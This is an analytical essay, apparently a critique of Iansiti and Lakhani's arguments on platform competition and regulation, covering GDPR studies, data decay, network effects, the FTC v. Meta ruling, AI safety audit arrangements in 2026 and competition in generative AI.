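Later research partly confirms the worry. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 popular websites and their outside suppliers of services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after enforcement began, the websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They tended to keep the biggest, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent, and the relative shares of Google and Facebook grew. The drop in supplier use and the rise in concentration had faded overall by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

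Small app makers seem to have suffered more. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They estimate that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new ones then fell by half. Some of those apps may have been the kind the law was meant to discourage, and their disappearance does not prove that the largest companies gained. Still, the two studies suggest that Iansiti and Lakhani were right to expect harm to competition. Lawmakers could reduce that harm by putting the heaviest duties only on large companies, as the Digital Markets Act does.

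### Regulators with experts and communities

Iansiti and Lakhani doubt that individual laws can keep up, because problems such as privacy and bias are hard to define and keep changing. They suggest that "the most important solution may be" collaborative bodies that have regulatory power and keep experts involved over the long term (p. 223). The experts would monitor companies, push for changes and develop new solutions. In an ordinary court case, by contrast, a judge hears from experts for a few weeks and then has to write an order that will last for years.

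Iansiti and Lakhani want communities of volunteers and companies to help. Their models are Linux and Wikipedia, which have clear roles and let many people find and fix mistakes. They cite Greenstein, Zhu and Gu, who measured political bias in thousands of Wikipedia articles and found that it tended to shrink as more people edited them. The editors also became less biased. Iansiti and Lakhani imagine similar new organizations, "perhaps with an even broader and more powerful mandate", working on problems such as algorithmic bias and fake news.

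Anyone can read Linux's code or a Wikipedia article, but a hub firm keeps its ranking software and data private. Volunteers could not have checked whether Cambridge Analytica had deleted its files. Before communities could oversee these firms, someone would have to make the firms open their systems to them, as Balkin proposed for regulators.

Openness may not be enough either, because a platform's audience, unlike Wikipedia's editors, has not chosen to look for errors. In March 2019 a gunman broadcast his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on Facebook. About 200 people are believed to have watched live, and according to Iansiti and Lakhani, apparently none of them reported it.

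The proposal for regulators takes up about a paragraph, so it leaves most of the design open. Iansiti and Lakhani don't say whether the new bodies could demand documents, impose fines or order a company to change its software. They also don't say who would appoint and pay the experts, or whether the experts could also work for the companies they oversee.

These gaps matter because of the risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Most of the people who best understand a hub firm's systems work there, used to work there or hope to work there. Iansiti has worked for some of these firms. He and Lakhani note that technology firms are building "sophisticated capabilities to help shape the outcome" of regulation, but they treat this mainly as an opportunity for cooperation.

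Their model for collaboration is the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded in 2016 to work with researchers and civil society groups on the responsible use of AI. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in 2020 because it had not found that the partnership changed its member companies' attitudes. A further danger is that an organization that can only advise may give companies credit for consulting their critics without requiring the companies to do anything.

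A body that combined expertise with power would need some protection against this. Lawmakers could fund it through a compulsory levy, so that no company could threaten to withdraw its money, and bar its experts from taking industry jobs for some years. They could also require it to publish its findings. Each protection has a drawback. A long ban on industry work, for example, would keep out some of the people who know most.

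### Two arrangements from 2026

Two recent attempts to oversee AI companies, neither proposed by Iansiti, show how much depends on these details. On September 29, 2026, the leaders of six companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord with President Trump. Under the accord, companies should have internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, but Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

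The companies have since promised to hire their auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. But the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, Stan (2026) reported in December in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large developers of the most advanced AI to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The accord will produce auditors sooner, and its regular meetings could keep experts involved as the technology changes. But a company can drop a voluntary audit when it becomes inconvenient, much as Facebook did not insist on auditing Cambridge Analytica after the first reports. The Illinois law removes that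 choice, although an audit's value still depends on the auditor's access and independence.

Secrecy is a problem for this kind of cooperation because outsiders cannot judge whether a regulator has grown too close to the companies if they cannot read the rules it applies. The federal government has a separate voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI systems. In September, a coalition of advocates objected to a confidential process in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) and asked Trump to make the framework public.

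## The 2021 papers on data, network size and competition

In two 2021 working papers, Iansiti argued that regulators overestimate how well large platforms' data and users protect them from competition. *Assessing the Strength of Network Effects in Social Network Platforms* (March 2021) is mainly about Facebook. *The Value of Data and Its Impact on Competition* (July 2021) is about the belief that whoever holds the most data wins. He wants authorities to judge network effects and data case by case. The two papers mostly give reasons to doubt the power of hub firms, which he had warned about in the 2017 article.

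Iansiti has a financial interest in this debate. The disclosures on page 257 of *Competing in the Age of AI* list expert work for Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon, and for the US Justice Department and European competition authorities. He also co-founded Keystone, a consultancy that provides expert witnesses. In *New Research Establishes First Data Value Framework*, Chatterjee, a Keystone partner, presents the July paper to litigators and regulators and ends by offering the services of the firm's experts, "including Professor Iansiti". Iansiti's clients have been on both sides of antitrust disputes, and the disclosures don't show that anyone paid for either paper. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had sued Facebook only months before the March paper, and the paper's conclusion was useful to Facebook. His claims are therefore worth checking against other people's measurements.

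### What makes data valuable

Iansiti disputes the belief that learning effects reinforce themselves, with a better product attracting more users, who supply more data, until nobody can catch up. He argues that the value of data depends on four factors. Quality means that the data is accurate, usable, relevant and recent. Scale refers to how much value each additional batch adds, which depends on whether it covers rare cases and whether lessons from one setting apply in another. Scope means that data can serve several purposes or becomes more useful when combined with other data. Uniqueness means that rivals cannot get the same data or a good substitute.

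A supermarket's millionth record of someone buying milk, for example, adds little to the first 999,999, and every other supermarket has similar records. A hospital's scans of a rare disease could be valuable even if there are only a few hundred, because each scan may add new information and few other hospitals may have similar ones.

Netflix is Iansiti's main example of a data lead that did not keep rivals out. It used customers' viewing histories to make recommendations, yet Amazon's Prime Video, Hulu, HBO and Disney Plus all took some of its market. Chatterjee's reasons are that extra viewing records barely improve recommendations past a certain point, and that a customer who switches to Disney Plus soon creates similar records there.

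This is good evidence that the company with more data doesn't always win. It is weaker evidence about hub firms, because Netflix never controlled a competitive bottleneck. A studio that disliked Netflix's terms could sell to another service or start its own, as Disney did. Viewers also choose a service largely for its shows, so matching Netflix's recommendations was never a rival's main challenge.

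Waymo's cars have to handle rare situations, so additional driving data remains useful for much longer than additional viewing records do. But what Waymo learns in one city may not apply in another. Chatterjee says autonomous driving is so complex that companies gain by cooperating, and notes that Waymo and a competitor, Argo, both published data for researchers. However, a company can publish some of its data and keep the rest. Argo closed in 2022, and Waymo now leads the robotaxi business. Money and engineering may explain this better than data, but robotaxis are no longer a good example of a market where competitors can do well despite the leader's data.

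In online advertising, the third case, Iansiti again concludes that a data lead does not necessarily lock out competitors. *Time and the Value of Data* (Valavi, Hestness and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier studies in support of this view. Arnold and colleagues argued in 2018 that more data does not improve advertising services, and Chiou and Tucker found in 2017 that old search data does little for the quality of search results. Yet in 2025 Judge Mehta ordered Google to share search data with rivals, which would be pointless if the data gave Google no advantage. Both views can be right if only recent data is valuable.

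### How fast data loses value

Valavi, Iansiti and their colleagues measured this with posts and comments from the discussion site Reddit, dating from 2006 to 2018. They trained a small version of OpenAI's GPT-2 language model on text from one period and tested how well it predicted the next word in text from another. Then they calculated how much text from the test period would have produced an equally good model. After about seven years, 100 megabytes of text was only as useful for training as 50 megabytes of current text.

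They also prove that when the world changes, even an unlimited amount of old data is only as useful as a limited amount of new data. A model trained on endless century-old letters would learn exactly how people wrote a hundred years ago, but it would still make mistakes about how people write now.

Old data can even make a model worse. Suppose a firm has 100 units of data and deletes the oldest 20. Its model improves if the remaining 80 units are more than 1.25 times as effective per unit as the original 100.

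Valavi and colleagues conclude that in a fast-changing business, a stock of historical data does not keep competitors out, because a rival with "sufficient" recent data can match the incumbent. But a rival usually needs users to get recent data, and the incumbent has more users.

*Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage*, a companion study by Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2021), estimated a half-life for each topic on Reddit, meaning the time in which text loses half its value for prediction. Lakhani and a researcher at Facebook's AI laboratory were also co-authors. The table uses the study's decay rates to compare a hypothetical incumbent that has collected data for 20 years with a rival that has done so for five. It assumes that the value of each year's data, after decay, simply adds up. The last two columns give the rival's useful data as a share of the incumbent's.

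| Reddit topic | Half-life in years | Rival that collects as much per year | Rival that collects a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | over 100 | 26% | 2.6% |
| All of Reddit | 8.2 | 42% | 4.2% |
| Politics | 4.6 | 56% | 5.6% |
| World news | 3.0 | 69% | 6.9% |

Fast decay helps a rival that is already as large as the incumbent. A rival with a tenth of the data flow gains much less, and in this example it could never get past 10 percent. Valavi and colleagues acknowledge that the importance of a growing user base "highlights the possibility of market dominance and concentration", and they want authorities to consider the flow of data as well as the stock.

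Their research supports Iansiti's complaint about regulators who look only at the volume of data, but it doesn't support leaving the largest firms alone. It suggests a regulator who wants to help Google's rivals should give them continuing access to new data. The exact rates come from a small model and one website, and data on shopping or ads may age much faster or slower.

### Facebook's clusters

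The March paper is partly a reply to the 2020 House report, which described Facebook as entrenched by strong network effects and high switching costs. Iansiti answers that Facebook's size is misleading because its network is clustered. If a user cares about only 20 friends, a new network has to persuade only those 20 to join. He adds that people multihome, so they can try a new network without leaving the old one, and he cites the success of Snapchat and TikTok.

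Facebook's history supports Iansiti's view. MySpace had many more users at first, but Facebook started with college students who already knew each other. Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, cite evidence that these closer connections helped Facebook overcome MySpace's lead.

However, most people belong to several groups. Someone whose classmates join a new app still has relatives and colleagues on Facebook, so they use both. Growing one group at a time also gives the incumbent time to notice a rival and buy it, which the FTC says happened when Facebook bought Instagram in 2012.

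Aral and colleagues provide the best check on how much connections are worth. They asked 19,923 American users of Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X how much money they would need to give up a platform for a month. Some participants had a chance of actually being paid to do so, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. The average ranged from $78 for X to $101 for Facebook. The researchers compared people with many and few connections and attributed 20 to 34 percent of this value to direct connections. Having twice as many Facebook friends was associated with only $5.04 more a month, about 5 percent of the Facebook average.

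These numbers fit Iansiti's view better than the view that doubling a network's size doubles its value to each user. Close relationships were also worth more than distant ones, as one would expect from his account of clusters. But the other 66 to 80 percent also includes network effects, because people who watch strangers' videos need strangers to post them.

The study is less favorable to his argument about multihoming. On every platform, people valued friends more if they were also connected to them elsewhere. Aral and colleagues think this suggests that the platforms are complements, like a phone and a headset, more than substitutes. If so, someone using both Facebook and LinkedIn does not show that either platform constrains the other. But this is only a correlation, and people may simply connect with their closest friends on every platform.

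### The conflict with the 2020 book

In 2020, Iansiti and Lakhani argued against break-ups because one of the pieces would win the market again, which requires strong network effects. A year later, Iansiti argued that network effects are often too weak to make a strong case for intervention. For any one company, the two arguments rest on opposite assumptions. A break-up of Facebook may fail if its network effects are strong, but then its critics are right to worry about its power. If those effects are weak, there is less to worry about, but the pieces could survive a break-up.

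The two positions are compatible if platforms differ. The points about clustering and multihoming predate the 2021 papers, since Chapter 6 of the book used them to explain why ride-hailing stays competitive. Iansiti could consistently say that break-ups are futile for some platforms and unnecessary for others, but he would then have to say which platforms belong in each group. Break-ups would make the most sense for a possible third group, whose network effects are strong enough to cause harm but too weak to reunite the pieces.

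Another difficulty is that platforms can change the features Iansiti cited as limits on Facebook, as Uber tried to do with its car leases. In a 2019 article that Martin summarizes, Iansiti and Feng Zhu had already said that successful platforms limit isolated clusters and minimize multihoming, which are those same features. A regulator who accepts the 2021 argument therefore has good reason to stop dominant platforms from making multihoming harder, even if it doesn't break them up.

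### The ruling in the Meta case

The FTC's case against Facebook, now Meta, tested many of these claims in court. The agency argued that Facebook and Instagram compete only with Snapchat and MeWe, a small network, in a market for "personal social networking". It also argued that Meta kept its monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Judge James Boasberg ruled that TikTok and YouTube belong in the same market.

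He found that the apps had become alike. Americans spent only 17 percent of their time on Facebook looking at friends' content, and 7 percent on Instagram. They spent most of it watching videos that an algorithm chose, many from strangers. Meta copied TikTok's short videos when TikTok's growth began to hurt Meta.

Boasberg gave the most weight to an experiment by John List, an economist who testified for Meta. List tracked the phones of 6,000 people and paid some of them $4 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram, which they reduced by about two-thirds. To find the closest substitutes, he divided each app's share of the freed-up time by its share of the person's time before the experiment. A ratio above 1 means people turned to the app more than their usual habits would predict. For those who gave up Facebook time, the ratio was 4 for Instagram, 2.7 for TikTok, 2.1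 for YouTube and 1.9 for Snapchat. TikTok and YouTube were therefore closer substitutes for Facebook than Snapchat, the main rival the FTC had named.

India's 2020 ban on TikTok gave a similar result in reverse. Nine months later, Indians were spending over 60 percent more time on Facebook, while a comparison group of other countries showed no change.

The FTC objected that people will switch to poor substitutes if a monopolist has already made its product bad enough, but Boasberg was not persuaded. List's method may have understated how closely the apps compete, because he paid individuals to leave while their friends stayed, whereas a worse Facebook would affect everyone at once.

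Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, studied this difference just before a planned US ban on TikTok. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, they surveyed 900 TikTok users aged 18 to 27 and compared the effect of one person losing TikTok with that of everyone losing it. Other social apps were closer substitutes when everyone lost it, especially for people who expected their friends to move to those apps. This evidence therefore helps Meta because network effects are strong, while Iansiti's defense of Facebook depends on their being weak.

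With TikTok and YouTube included, Meta had about 30 percent of the time people spent in the market. Without YouTube it had 54 percent, still below what courts usually require for a monopoly. Iansiti was right that TikTok was a serious competitor, and he said so before Facebook added its own version of TikTok's videos. But TikTok attracted users with a feed based on their interests, where they spend more than 70 percent of their time. It did not have to win over clusters of friends or rebuild users' social networks.

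The ruling does not settle whether Facebook was a monopoly when it bought Instagram and WhatsApp. The law the FTC relied on allows an injunction only against a current or imminent violation, and Boasberg said that the market the agency defined may have existed in 2012, 2014 or even 2020. The case also shows that the main drawback of judging each platform separately is delay. The FTC sued in 2020 and got its ruling five years later, after the market had changed. Supporters of Iansiti's argument can say that competition solved the problem faster than the court did, while critics can answer that Facebook had many years to profit from the two purchases and will now keep both.

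The FTC has appealed. Meta told the appeals court in August 2026 that friends' posts make up less than 15 percent of Facebook's news feed, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). The US Chamber of Commerce also asked the court not to revive the case, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*. In October the FTC was still urging the court to revive it, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

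### Generative AI

Generative AI looks like a favorable case for Iansiti's argument. In *Contested Ground* (2025), Asoni, Farronato and two co-authors argue that a chatbot has weaker network effects than Facebook because it helps each person separately. Providers also find it harder to learn from users, since a conversation gives a less clear signal than a click on a search result. And because every answer uses costly computing power, providers charge for their better services, so a newcomer can compete on price. The Harvard Business School AI Institute summarizes the article in *Is GenAI Heading for a Tech Monopoly?*

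They surveyed 323 business leaders in May 2025. Nearly 90 percent said their organizations made some use of generative AI, and most used several models. Three of the four authors work for Charles River Associates, an economic consultancy, two of them in its European competition practice. The article therefore warrants the same caution as Iansiti's papers.

The survey is also a year and a half old and describes firms that were still experimenting. They may settle on one supplier once they have built their own software and records around it. Some of the multihoming also relied largely on one company's models. Respondents often combined ChatGPT with Microsoft's Copilot, which ran largely on models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

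Control of the inputs is the stronger reason for concern. Asoni and his co-authors count about 1,600 firms that make AI applications, but they find that chip design and manufacture remain highly concentrated. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, design chips and have partnerships with leading model developers. A customer who uses three chatbots has little protection if all three depend on the same chip supplier, because that supplier can raise its price for all of them.

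Asoni and his co-authors reply that expansion into other layers can increase competition. Nvidia, the chip designer, has supported CoreWeave, a newer cloud company that competes with Amazon and Microsoft. This may well lower the price of cloud computing, but CoreWeave still depends on Nvidia for its chips. Neither of Iansiti's 2021 arguments does much to explain this dependence, because a chip supplier's power comes from scarce products and factories that take years to build. The 2017 idea of a competitive bottleneck fits better, although the bottleneck here is access to computing power rather than to customers.
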